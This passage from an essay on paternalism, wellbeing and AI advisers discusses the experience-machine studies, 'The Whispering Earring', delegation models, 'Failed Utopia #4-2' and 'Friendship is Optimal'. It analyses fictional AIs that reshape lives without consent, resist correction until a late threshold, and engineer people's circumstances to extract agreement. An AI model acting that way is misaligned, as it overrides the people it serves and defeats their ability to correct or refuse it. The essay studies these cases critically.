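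According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rowland's study is badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people explained their choices, and only one of the seventy-three said it made no difference. People who thought the lives equally good should also have ticked the two boxes about equally often. The eight votes for the machine would then imply at most about sixteen such people, which would still leave sixty-five of the eighty-one with a real preference for reality.

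That reply doesn't address what philosophers call the freebie problem. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true. If two lives are equally pleasant, she will always choose the real one, because she gives up no pleasure by doing so and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is better. She can still be almost certain that reality doesn't matter. So Rowland's result can show that people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much. Nozick's original question is a more demanding test, because anyone who chooses reality has to give up pleasure for it.

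The freebie problem is less serious for Lin's version, in which readers judge which life is better, not which to choose. Someone who is nearly sure that hedonism is true should answer that the lives are probably equally good, whichever one she would choose.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer hedonists another reply. The person in Crisp's first life makes real discoveries that help other people, while the person in the machine helps nobody. Readers may be admiring the first life for its good effects and mistaking that admiration for a judgement about how well the life goes for the person living it. But the comparison can be made without good effects. Imagine that one person spends a week climbing alone in the hills, another spends it in a tank, only seeming to climb, and neither ever tells anyone about it. If the climber's week still seems better for her, moral admiration can't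 easily explain why.

### A machine that nobody chose

The main results are easier to weigh together if they are arranged by how many people chose real life:

| Case | Which life is pleasanter? | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Boris, with equal happiness (Rowland) | Neither | 90% |
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | The machine | 84% |
| A machine without real people (Weijers) | The machine | 58% |
| Already inside, real life unknown (De Brigard) | Unknown | 54% |
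| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | The machine | 45% |
| Friends and family have all plugged in (Weijers) | The machine | 32% |
| Already inside, real life in prison (De Brigard) | The machine, by far | 13% |

The experiments support Nozick's claim that people value more than how their lives feel fairly well. Most people prefer reality when they would lose no pleasure by choosing it, and many will give up some pleasure for it, especially if their friends are there. But the results contradict the stronger claim that hardly anyone would trade reality for happiness. The thought experiment alone also does not refute hedonism, since a hedonist can still say that people care about some things that do not benefit them.

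Even a unanimous answer in these experiments would not settle what to think of a guardian. Nozick's user decides for herself whether to plug in, and she writes her own programme. Nobody interferes with her, so the case involves no paternalism on Dworkin's definition. She is free to refuse, whereas Underhill refused on the first day and it made no difference. If everyone surveyed accepted the machine, that would still not give anyone permission to plug people in without asking, just as a popular operation still requires each patient's consent.

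The experiments give a reason to distrust a guardian's defence that people will thank it afterwards. In Weijers's study, 16 per cent of students said they would enter Nozick's machine, but 46 per cent of De Brigard's first group, who imagined that somebody had put them in one by mistake, said they would stay. They were different students answering different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a guardian could get far more approval by asking people after it had acted than it would have had at the start.

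A guardian also has to choose for other people, and Weijers's students chose differently for a stranger than for themselves. In versions of his scenario that were otherwise alike, about 12 per cent more of them would put a stranger in the machine than would enter it themselves. The instructions told them to think only of what was best for the stranger. A guardian that reasoned as they did would sometimes put people in the machine who would have refused to enter it.

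It would be better to ask people repeatedly whether they want to stay in the machine. The psychologist Joshua Greene imagines a company that wakes its clients every ten years, tells them that they are in a machine, and asks whether they want to continue. One client chose her programme forty years ago and has already renewed it three times, though she remembers none of this. The company is more considerate than any guardian described so far, and it really lets its clients leave. But this woman's friends, loved ones and projects are all in the machine, and she remembers no other life when the company asks her.

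## Advice that replaces its user's judgement: "The Whispering Earring"

In Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012), from *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a small topaz earring whispers to whoever puts it on, "Better for you if you take me off." It says this only once, whereas the company Greene imagined asks its clients every ten years whether they want to leave. If the wearer keeps it on, the earring advises her on her other decisions. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what she would have thought of herself. It has no purpose of its own and only tells her what will make her happiest, even if that means doing a poor job at work and spending the rest of the day in bed.

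At first the earring advises its wearer only on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know her, it also tells her when to go to sleep and what to have for breakfast, which turns out to be exactly what she wanted. Eventually it switches to hisses and clicks, each of which stands for a muscle movement, such as contracting the biceps by about 35 per cent. With practice she obeys the sounds without noticing. A book records the lives of 274 wearers. None of them regretted following the advice, and most ended up rich and much loved, with large, happy families.

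A sage called Kadmi Rachumion investigates. The priests who prepare the dead for burial admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and language, had wasted away, while the parts that control reflexes had grown. Kadmi puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and advises the city to lock it in its deepest vault. Alexander doesn't reveal what the earring told Kadmi.

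Like Nozick's machine, the earring isn't paternalistic, since a wearer can disobey it or remove it. But if the earring is always right, its first piece of advice, to take it off, was right too, and its prosperous wearers would have been better off without it. The records are also puzzling, because they contain no wearer who disobeyed the earring without regretting it, yet everyone who kept it on had disobeyed it once. Either all of them regretted keeping it, or whoever compiled the records didn't count ignoring the first advice as disobedience.

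The earring's later advice doesn't contradict its warning, because it is the best advice for someone who is still wearing the earring. So Alexander stipulates that wearing it is bad for people and leaves readers to work out why.

### What Alexander meant by it

Alexander apparently meant the story to warn about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", though most readers take it as a warning about technology. The phrase comes from a follow-up he wrote within days of the story. Frontpage reproduces a 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that quotes it. In the follow-up, he admitted that the parable hadn't worked and said he had not meant to warn against technology that isn't truly part of its user.

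The story's closing lines fit this intention. A commentator remarks that it is well that people are so foolish, or what little freedom they have would be wasted on them, and that one must never take the shortest path between two points. This presumably means that someone who always knows the best way to get what she wants has nothing left to decide. The rest of the story fits the intention less well. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the earring has a mind of its own, and that a person who learned to make such good decisions herself would have an unusually busy brain, not a withered one.

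### How reasonable steps add up

Readers usually take the story to show that a series of reasonable choices can lead to an outcome the wearer would have refused had she known of it at the start. The earring's advice on each decision is better than her own idea, so it is reasonable to follow it every time. But an ability weakens when it isn't used, and she eventually becomes unable to choose.

A small model shows how this could happen. Nadia faces decisions with two options, so guessing would be right half the time. Her device is right 95 per cent of the time, and she starts out being right 70 per cent of the time. She loses a fifth of her remaining advantage over guessing in each year that she leaves every decision to the device, and regains a fifth of what she has lost in each year that she decides for herself.

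Nadia also wants to run her own life, and would accept 30 extra mistakes in every 100 decisions to do so. Before she starts using the device, living without it would mean only 25 extra mistakes, so she would refuse it if she had to choose between leaving everything to it and never using it. But the device offers help with one decision at a time, and getting help with one decision makes no noticeable difference to her skill or to who is running her life.

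| Years of leaving everything to the device | Nadia's own accuracy | Extra mistakes per 100 when she quits | Years before quitting pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25 | At once |
| 1 | 66% | 29 | At once |
| 2 | 63% | 32 | 5 |
| 5 | 57% | 38 | 13 |
| 10 | 52% | 43 | 18 |

After about fifteen months, quitting would lead to more than the 30 mistakes she is willing to accept. She would be worse off in the early years and would make up the loss only as her skill returned. Quitting might still be sensible at thirty, even after ten years with the device, but at seventy she might not live long enough to benefit. She also has to make this decision with judgement that is now little better than a coin toss. She could ask the device, but if it is like the earring, it advised her on the first day to take it off and won't repeat that advice.

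The numbers are invented, but mathematicians have studied similar equations. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose reliance on AI changes along with her skill. She delegates more when the AI's work looks better than her own and less when it looks worse. Depending on where she starts, she ends up in one of two stable states: fully skilled and independent, or unskilled and completely dependent.

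In Huang and Vishnoi's model with its standard settings, if a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the person stays independent if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks. If both have a skill of 0.95, the limit falls to about one task in forty. They also prove that with a better AI, more starting levels of delegation lead to dependence. A person can do better with the AI for some time before she does worse than she would have done alone.

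People in that model escape dependence because practice eventually makes them better than the AI, but nobody can become better than the earring. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses similar equations, in which the independent state stops being stable as the AI approaches perfect capability. In its simulations, human capability stays above 0.8 while the AI's is below 0.8, then drops to 0.16 when the AI's reaches 0.9.

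Recovery is also much slower than Nadia's. Park and colleagues assume that people need some skill to build on, so a person with none relearns about twenty-five times more slowly than a person with half. That assumption matters a great deal, and there is little evidence for it. They fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields to a single measurement, and they acknowledge that this cannot test the equations.

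Even if the arithmetic is right, a defender of the earring can question the last step of the argument. Nadia would have refused complete dependence at the beginning, but ten years later she may be glad of it. The argument depends on giving her earlier judgement more weight, which is plausible here because she could still judge well when she made it.

Handing over one's judgement also affects other people. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI that offers relief from the fatigue of deciding by choosing people's dinners, jobs, partners and votes. An adviser that always picks the right dinner harms nobody else, but if it picks everyone's vote, the election measures only the adviser's opinion. Tocqueville similarly feared that dependent citizens would forget how to choose their rulers.

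### Is the wearer still there?

One of the story's first readers asked why it matters who is living such a successful life, as long as somebody is. Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, adopted her goals and then lived a similar but better life. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests that they want to be around to achieve their goals, not just to have them achieved. But a brain-eating worm is also disgusting, and it is hard to know how much of the refusal comes from disgust.

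The strongest defence of the earring is an April 2026 essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*. It argues that if a wearer's neocortex is gone and she still leads a coherent life among people who love her, her memories and plans must be stored somewhere, and the earring is the only place left. On this view, her mind has moved into the earring. The essay appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as continuity of memory and character, whatever physical form it takes.

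The essayist takes stimulants for ADHD and doesn't feel that they betray his real self, because they help him do what he already wanted to do. People don't consciously work out the muscle movements needed to pronounce a word, so he sees nothing especially horrible in leaving those movements to an earring. He treats the opening warning as a sign of honesty, since it gives wearers who would regard what follows as death a chance to leave. He suspects that the earring wouldn't warn someone with his views, though Kadmi found that it had warned every wearer.

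He compares the earring with the jewel in Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990). Everybody in Egan's world carries a jewel, a small computer that learns to respond exactly as their brain would. Surgeons then remove the brain and let the jewel take over.

But the jewel copies a person's decisions, including the bad ones, while the earring makes better ones. Suppose Nadia would always have stood by a difficult friend, even though she'd be happier without him. The jewel would stand by him too, but the earring would drop him. A few changes like that might look like growing up, but after thousands there might not be much of Nadia left. Alexander never says whether the wearers kept their characters, only that they prospered.

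Storing information about a person may not be enough to keep the person alive. A biologist who could predict everything an ant did would not have an ant living in her head. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that the wearers' consciousness might gradually fade without moving anywhere else.

Another reader, replying to a second copy of *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, argues that an earring could only approximate its wearer, and that checking how good the approximation is might take more computing power than anyone has. Someone answered that a person could change slightly and still be the same person, so the copy needn't be exact. That seems right, but it doesn't help with the checking, because the wearer's family couldn't tell a poor copy that behaved well from a good one.

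Another objection, which applies whether or not the wearer has died, is that advice can serve a person's goal while taking away the activity. One critic of the essay remarked that if Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. A participant in the Hacker News discussion made the same point about someone who does a crossword while a voice whispers every letter. She finishes sooner and makes no mistakes, but she hasn't solved it.

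Defenders of the earring can reasonably reply that if Nadia wants to solve the crossword herself, the earring will know this and keep quiet. That reply is harder to make about her whole life. The earring recommends what will make her happiest, and at any given moment she will probably be happier with its choice of breakfast than with her own. If running her own life is good for her apart from how it feels, the earring will sacrifice that good too readily. This may be what Nozick meant when he complained about machines living people's lives for them. A hedonist would say that nothing has gone wrong, and the essayist thinks that effort and uncertainty were only ever useful because people lacked perfect advice.

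He could add that once the earring is part of Nadia, its choices are her choices. But the earring never gives her a reason. It tells her only that something would be better, and later only which muscle to move, so she can't weigh its reasoning against her own or notice that she disagrees with it, as she could with a thought of her own. This objection seems stronger than the claim that the earring kills its wearers, because it applies even if Nadia is alive and well.

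### Using it only sometimes

Several readers thought they could keep the earring's benefits and avoid the damage. One of Alexander's commenters said he would wear it for a day or two each week, and take it off for a month if it recommended something for no reason he could see. If Nadia wore hers two days a week, her own accuracy would settle at about 64 per cent. Over the whole week she would be right 73 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than if she had never worn it. She would do better to save it for decisions that matter a lot and teach her little, such as choosing a surgeon.

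Another commenter asked whether people learn faster with or without the earring. An adviser that explained its advice might make Nadia better at deciding on the days when she didn't wear it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a less hopeful case, in which people who work with an AI learn something, but much less than they would by doing the task alone.

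Park and colleagues estimate that a rule requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI would leave them with 92 per cent more capability than they would have without it. In the simple model, the same rule would keep Nadia's accuracy at only 54 per cent, because she relearns no faster than she forgets. If she relearned four times as fast, it would keep her accuracy at 60 per cent. Whether a little practice is enough depends on how quickly people relearn a skill, which surely differs between skills such as navigation and choosing a husband.

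In a 2026 post, a writer with the earring in mind described keeping a diary with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a couple of months. The writer was getting through tasks they had put off for years. When they reported failing at something, Claude would reply that they had done well that day or suggest one small part to do next. The writer had rules about what to hand over to Claude. It could comment on a choice between job offers but not make it, and the writer thought it would have been very wrong to let it write the post.

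The writer also predicted that their perfectionism would fade away and that they would be happy about it, although the thought made them sad at the time. This is a mild, voluntary example of an adviser changing the person who will later judge its advice. The writer couldn't tell whether Claude was teaching them to manage alone or weakening a muscle they had stopped using. They also usually have more energy in spring, so Claude may not deserve all the credit. A month without it would have helped to answer both questions. (Researchers have begun to measure lost skill among users of real AI, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that small losses of control can compound.)

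The withered brains make the earring easy to refuse, as one of the first commenters complained. He proposed a subtler device called Consequence Glasses, which change how things seem to the wearer. People who would make good partners look more beautiful, bad career ideas come in an annoying voice, and salad tastes amazing. The wearer can adjust the strength with a dial, even down to nothing.

The wearer receives no instructions and so never feels that someone else is in charge. The glasses also seem to pass Colburn's test for covert influence, because the wearer knows about them and chose the setting. Their inventor still worried that the only way to find out whether to wear them might be to put them on and look in a mirror.

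### Four changes to the adviser

In Gwern's *The Diamond Earrings*, the wearer still obeys an earring but chooses the orders. Anyone may take an earring from a pillar in the market and tell it what to make them do, and it then controls their body for a year. A man who has told it to make him work may scream for rest, but his body keeps working. At the end of the year, the athlete is lean and the scholar has written something nobody can refute, and then they collapse and weep.

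The wearer of a diamond earring chooses his own goal, which seems to answer the complaint that somebody else is living his life, though he chooses it on one day and then can't learn from what happens for a year. The diamonds are "often right and often wrong", because they are only as wise as the orders people give them. Unlike the whispering earring, which adapts to its wearer so well that she stops thinking, the diamond holds a man to his plan even after he changes his mind.

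In Stanisław Lem's "Automatthew's Friend" (1964), the adviser also sits in its owner's ear, but it has no power over his muscles. It is rational, selfless and indestructible. When its owner's situation looks hopeless, it concludes that he would suffer less if he ended his life quickly, and recommends this out of concern for him. It may have calculated the odds correctly, but it treats his wish to go on hoping as a mistake, whereas a friend might see the same odds and keep him company. The owner still has his own judgement, though, and can reject advice he finds monstrous.

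In Marshall Brain's "Manna" (2003), a fast-food chain gives its staff headsets, through which a program called Manna tells them each step of every job, down to cleaning the toilets. A reader in the Hacker News discussion calls it a less mystical version of the earring. Both give instructions that are easy to follow and leave nothing to decide. But Manna serves the restaurant rather than the wearer, so it has no reason to suggest a slower pace that would spare a worker's back and cost the company money.

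As other employers adopt the program, its copies share records, so a worker fired by one business struggles to find a job anywhere. In practice, workers can't take off the headset. The same could happen even with an adviser that served its user. A commenter on the essay in defence of the earring wondered whether people would demand that everyone wear one, to protect themselves from their neighbours' bad decisions.

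Forster's *The Machine Stops* extends the dependence to a whole society. Kuno tells his mother, Vashti, that he visited the surface without permission. He had to train for it, because people who live by pressing buttons have hardly any muscle. He paced the railway platform outside his room until he ached, and practised holding a pillow at arm's length. The Machine's repair equipment dragged him back underground. People's weakness is partly deliberate, since the authorities kill babies who look likely to grow too strong.

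Later the music develops a gasping noise. Vashti complains, a committee promises repairs, and after a while people get used to the noise, and to mouldy fruit too. Then the beds stop appearing, and the equipment that repairs the Machine turns out to need repair itself. Nobody alive understands the whole Machine, and the people who work on it each know only one part.

An occasional breakdown isn't enough to justify refusing the device. If Nadia's device failed completely for one year in twenty and left her guessing, she would still be right about 93 per cent of the time overall. She could also ask her neighbours for help during that year. The Machine, by contrast, fails for everyone at once, so nobody has neighbours who can manage without it.

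More frequent failures might have saved the people of the underground city. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures leave people with 2.7 times as much capability, because they have to practise. But failures can only help people who respond by doing the work themselves, and Vashti's friends lower their standards instead. As the city collapses, Kuno tells his mother that he has met people living on the surface, hidden in the mist and the ferns. These outcasts, whom the Machine expelled as a punishment, are the only people who have had to learn to live without it.

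## Happiness imposed by an AI: "Failed Utopia #4-2"

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" warns nobody, unlike the whispering earring, which warns its wearer once and can be taken off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher best known for arguing that a badly designed superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published the story online in January 2009.

### A genie with 107 precautions

Stephen Grass wakes in a windowless stone cell. He looks younger, a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is missing. With him are the most beautiful woman he has ever seen and a withered figure that tells him a fable. A fool who was nearly wise found an infant genie and raised it to grant a single wish, that people should be happy, because he thought it contained all other wishes. He made the genie never want to lie or tamper with human minds, and he gave it 107 precautions to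 follow. One day the genie grew up in about three hours.

The woman explains that the genie is an AI that made itself smarter and smarter. It has stopped Stephen's body from ageing, any wound will heal, and he can live on cake. Guards in the air prevent lethal violence. There is no industry, so people will have to reinvent their technology, but the climate is mild and food is easy to gather.

The AI has also ended his marriage. It says that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but that their desires differ too much for either to make the other as happy as possible, and it won't alter their minds to change that. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women to a distant world, and created new partners for everyone. The woman in the cell is one of these partners, a real person with feelings who came into existence five minutes ago. Stephen's wife, Helen, and their daughter,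 Lisa, are alive and well. But men will need decades to build ships that could reach them, and the AI predicts that Helen won't stay faithful that long.

When Stephen protests, the AI replies that it can predict all his arguments. It knows how people would have wanted its maker to design it if they had foreseen the result, but it says, "I was not programmed to care." He asks it to die. It tells him that 89.8 per cent of humanity has now made the same request, and that one of its precautions takes effect at 90 per cent. Then it vanishes, leaving everything it has done in place. Stephen walks outside, where the Earth is a bright blue spark in the sky, and vomits on the new grass.

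### A wrong target and a late correction

The AI knows what Stephen wants. It tells him so, and it has no wish to lie. The problem is therefore not a false belief about him that better information would correct, such as the belief that he was secretly tired of his wife. One reader did blame the AI's information, since the fool had taught it about happiness from old tales and legends. The AI's prediction that Stephen will soon be happier is easier to doubt, because some people would surely spend the rest of their lives resenting the loss of a husband or wife. But Yudkowsky seems to stipulate that the prediction is true, and the story would be much less interesting if it weren't.

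The AI in the story has all the facts about Stephen but pursues the wrong target. It aims to make him happy, though he would give up some happiness to keep his promises to Helen. In Dworkin's terms it is a strong paternalist, since it overrules Stephen's ends and not just his choice of means. A hedonist would have to say that it picked the right target, at least for Stephen's own wellbeing.

The fool left people's objections off his list of precautions because he knew that people are often wrong about what will make them happy. He forgot that they can know what will make them happy and still care more about something else.

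His rule for correcting the AI then acts too late to help. It counts requests for the AI's death, which people make only after they find out what the AI has done. The 90 per cent limit is demanding, since roughly one person in twenty is under three and can't ask for anything, and some readers suggested 70 or 50 instead. But with a limit of 50 per cent, the AI would have died only a little sooner, when the men were already on Mars. He would have done better to make the AI ask for approval first, or reverse its changes before it died.

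The timing of the vote also matters, because the AI expects people to be considerably happier in about a week. If it had waited until then to count the requests, the total might never have reached 90 per cent. One reader thought the story would have been more disturbing if the number fell as people got comfortable, leaving Stephen as one of the last rebels. Experiments on Nozick's machine make that ending believable, because people seem more willing to stay in a machine than to enter one.

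Reversing the changes would also get harder with time. The new partners are people too, and after a few happy years, sending everyone home would break up the new relationships just as the AI broke up Stephen's.

### Why the precautions failed

Yudkowsky had already explained the trouble with lists of precautions in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The man can't go in, but he has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome he specifies occurs. It has no mind and doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of his mother and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body away from the building, which meets his specification.

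If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. He didn't think to exclude these outcomes because a human rescuer would never consider them. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. Time almost always resets if he presses it, which should rule out anything that would upset him. But this also makes it more likely that he can't reach the button, and a burning beam falls on him as he stretches out his hand.

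The same thing happens with a list of precautions about happiness. Suppose an AI has five plans and, of the plans its maker hasn't forbidden, it chooses the one that adds the most happiness.

| Plan | Added happiness | Forbidden? | Would people choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewire everyone's brain for bliss | 100 | Yes | No |
| Tell everyone comforting lies | 90 | Yes | No |
| Separate men and women and create new partners | 80 | No | No |
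| Move people away from relatives who upset them | 75 | No | No |
| End ageing and leave families together | 60 | No | Yes |

The AI separates men and women. If its maker added a 108th precaution against that, it would move people away from their relatives instead. The precautions rule out some plans but don't change how the AI ranks the rest, so people get the plan they want only if the maker has thought to rule out every worse plan that the AI ranks higher.

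An AI that can think of more plans makes this much harder. If 1,000 bad plans score above the good one, and the list has an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that it catches them all is about one in 23,000. Even at 99.9 per cent, at least one gets through nearly two times out of three, and the AI will then choose a bad plan.

Real precautions aren't independent, and a single broad one can rule out thousands of plans. The rule "Do nothing to people who haven't agreed to it" would have kept Stephen on Earth. Yudkowsky concludes in the essay that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This seems too strong for small jobs and weak devices, and he allows that some genies aren't powerful enough to be dangerous, but it is more convincing for a machine that can rearrange planets.

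In December 2008, a few weeks before the story appeared, he made the same point in *What I Think, If Not Why*, arguing that English phrases such as "make people happy" can't describe the values a safe AI would need.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Many people have objected that an AI clever enough to move humanity to Mars would also be clever enough to understand what the fool meant. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied to an early version of this objection from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had told him not to assume that an AI would miss distinctions that are trivial to humans. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore later argued that a machine which thought "maximise human pleasure" meant putting everyone on a drug drip would be too confused about the world to be dangerous.

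The objection works against a machine that takes words too literally, but not against Stephen's captor, which says that it fully understands him. A machine can know what people want without wanting to give it to them, just as a con man may understand his victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that AI would find human values very hard to understand. He wrote that the essay was about how much a designer would have to get into an AI to make it want the right things. The misreading is easy to make because the Outcome Pump, the machine in the essay, understands nothing. "Failed Utopia #4-2" illustrates his point more clearly.

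Language models now understand the intent behind a wish. If someone asks one how to get their mother out of a burning building, it will tell them to call the fire brigade. So Hibbard and Loosemore were right that a capable AI would understand such requests. Whether it acts on that understanding depends on the goals it learned in training.

Still, an AI's understanding could make its designers' job easier. The fool had to choose a target before his genie understood much about people. The developers of a language model can start with a system that already has a good idea of what people would object to, then train it to act on that idea instead of writing out a whole morality as a list of rules. But they still have to check that the training worked, which is harder when the AI understands them well enough to predict which answers would reassure them.

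### Readers who would accept it

The day before the story appeared, Yudkowsky published an essay, *Interpersonal Entanglement*, criticising a joke from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a great improvement for most of humanity. He used "catgirls" to mean made-to-order partners with no minds of their own. He half agreed with the joke, since he thought any vision of the future should be at least that much fun. But he objected that human love is one of the most complex things people do, and that life would be simpler and poorer without it. In the story, he gave the new partners minds, but many readers still thought the AI had done people a favour.

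One reader, Wegrzanowski, asked whether the utopia had really failed. He called it an "epic improvement" on the present and said it needed only catgirls to be more or less finished. Others pointed out that nobody would age, and that men and women could meet again in a few decades if they still wanted to. Yudkowsky found these disagreements "a bit shocking" and suspected his readers of being contrary. He asked how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. But he also said he would probably press a button to swap the real world for the one in the story, because people were dying and it would give humanity more time to build a better AI.

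Other readers disliked the story for what it left out. One wrote that even a five-year-old would ask, "but what about my friends who are girls". The AI's argument covers only romance, but its solution also separates brothers from sisters and fathers from daughters. The story doesn't mention gay people, and one commenter suggested that they might be on a moon. Critics also thought the story treated women purely as objects of love and sex. A defender replied that the scene lasts about ten minutes, that Stephen is in shock, and that the AI is supposed to be wrong. This is a fair defence of the AI's speech, but it is less convincing about Stephen, who never mentions Lisa after the AI tells him he has lost her.

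Yudkowsky seems to have wanted readers to feel that something had gone terribly wrong, but they were comparing the story's world with different things. Compared with the present, it offers an end to ageing and murder but imposes a long separation on families. That separation seems needless to anyone who considers that the same AI could have ended ageing and left families alone. His regular readers may also have been comparing the story with the AI disasters he usually wrote about, in which everybody dies. One of them suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present but much worse than it could be, and Yudkowsky liked it.

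The benefits also make it hard to tell what readers think of the separation itself. If the AI had created the new partners but left everyone to age and die as before, it would probably have had far fewer defenders. *Brave New World* has the opposite problem, since Huxley surrounds happiness with horrors. Yudkowsky's willingness to press the button doesn't excuse an AI that made that choice for everyone.

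### Consent from someone who keeps asking

In "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, the AI does need people's consent. According to the plot summary on TV Tropes, a website about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, the head of the game studio and a leading AI expert, builds an AI version of the cartoon's Princess Celestia, known as CelestAI. Its only goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It does this by uploading people's minds into the game's world, and it may upload only those who agree.

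Iceman's story also divided its readers. Gwern's *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, reports that readers split fairly evenly between seeing a utopia and a horrifying dystopia. A typical reader thought the story's world would be hell, but better than the world today. TV Tropes notes that some fans had to be told that Iceman meant the story as horror. A reader in *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi* would choose CelestAI's world over the present one because it preserves much of what people value, but doesn't call it the best possible world.

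The horror comes largely from how CelestAI gets consent. According to TV Tropes, it keeps asking however often a person refuses, and it counts any agreement, even one made in anger or frustration. A single yes is therefore enough for an upload. If a man who doesn't want to go has a 1 per cent chance each day of saying yes because he is tired or upset, the chance that he has agreed is about 50 per cent after 69 days and 97 per cent after a year. If the daily chance is one in a thousand, it reaches about 97 per cent in ten years.

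CelestAI can arrange a bad day instead of waiting for one. It tells the studio's staff only what it believes to be true, but it chooses which truths to tell them and when. It maintains that it isn't coercion to put people in situations where their own choices make them more likely to upload. Suppose it persuades a lonely man's only friend to upload first, then asks the man again that evening. Nobody has lied to him or forced him. But if he found out that CelestAI had planned his loneliness, he might no longer regard his decision to upload as his own, so the influence would probably fail Colburn's test.

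The consent rule has the same weakness as the fool's precautions. It forbids CelestAI to upload people who haven't agreed, but lets it choose the most effective way of getting them to agree. Hanna could have made the rule stricter by requiring people to say yes three times, a month apart. A man with a 1 per cent chance of giving in each time would then have only one chance in a million of giving in all three times. That would protect him if his bad days came by chance, but CelestAI could arrange for him to have one each time he was asked.

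## Fun theory: what a world worth living in would need

The fool in "Failed Utopia #4-2" gave his genie 107 precautions but thought much less about what people would do all day once it had finished. Yudkowsky published the story near the end of a series of essays on that subject, which he called fun theory. The series ran from December 2008 to January 2009.

*Fun Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines fun theory as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. The main question is what people would want to do, day after day, when nobody is hungry, ill or afraid. Yudkowsky asked it because he thought that if people can't picture a future they would like to live in, they may lose the motivation to work for one. Opponents of life-extension research often say that longer lives would be boring, and George Orwell remarked that the Christian heaven, as writers usually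 portray it, would attract nobody.

Yudkowsky starts from the view that a good life has many ingredients, including love, learning, challenge and pleasure. A guardian that maximised only one of them would leave people without the rest. His view resembles an objective list theory of wellbeing, except that he takes the items from what humans value.

### The laws under six heads

Yudkowsky condensed the essays into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), addressed to "the would-be author or futurist". He prefers to imagine a typical day in the life of someone who has lived in a utopia for a while, rather than judge it by how people feel when they first hear about it. A poor, exhausted peasant will be delighted to learn that he need never work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but two months later he may be wondering what to do.

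Most of the other laws concern novelty and learning, challenges that match a person's skill, acting by one's own strength, ties to particular people, limits on tempting offers, and gradual change.

Yudkowsky argues that people get bored with an activity when they have nothing more to learn from it. A child loses interest in noughts and crosses when she realises that careful players always draw, even though she has played only a few of the 255,168 possible games. Cleverer people reach that point sooner, so a guardian that made everyone more intelligent and changed nothing else might make boredom worse. But people who become cleverer can also take up subjects that used to be too hard for them. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to get smarter slowly enough to absorb the change, and to discover some things for themselves.

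He observes that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. A guardian should clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges. He also worries that competition in a large society leaves few people able to be the best at anything. Human ancestors lived in bands of around fifty. If a band had ten skills worth being known for, up to one member in five could be the best at something. Among six billion people with a million specialities, at most one in 6,000 could be, and everyone else can see the winners on television.

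Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas fictional utopias tend to give people increasingly powerful buttons that they understand less and less. Yudkowsky would have people use their own brains and bodies, or tools they know how to build, and become more formidable over time. The people in Vashti's underground city instead became less capable as they relied on a machine they didn't understand.

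He values ties to particular people because dealing with other minds keeps life complicated, the same reason he objected to made-to-order partners. He also wants events to have lasting consequences, because someone who plays one splendid game after another and carries nothing over doesn't have a life story.

Finally, life should keep getting better, partly in ways that people can't foresee. Yudkowsky advises changing surroundings before minds, and making small changes to minds before large ones. Suppose a shy man wants to enjoy parties. A guardian could find him smaller gatherings, then ease his panic, and only much later alter his temperament. At each stage he could judge the result with a mind much like the one that asked for it, so his satisfaction would be better evidence than Sledge's.

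### Fixed rules instead of constant help

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky says he once thought courts followed precedent out of respect for the past, which struck him as foolish. He later learned another reason, that people can plan only if they can predict what the courts will do. A guardian that steps in whenever it sees an improvement makes planning difficult in the same way as a judge who ignores precedent.

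Yudkowsky thinks strong help can go wrong in two ways. It can cut the connection between what people choose and what happens to them, and people can come to rely on it so completely that they stop trying, as some heirs with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. A guardian might avoid the second problem by pretending to be unreliable, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do.

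He illustrates the first problem with a sum of money. An AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750, but it wants her to have at least $1 million, so it gives her $250. On one view, she has made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. On another, her work made no difference, because if the AI had expected her to do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Compare a second AI, which gives her $1 million whatever she does:

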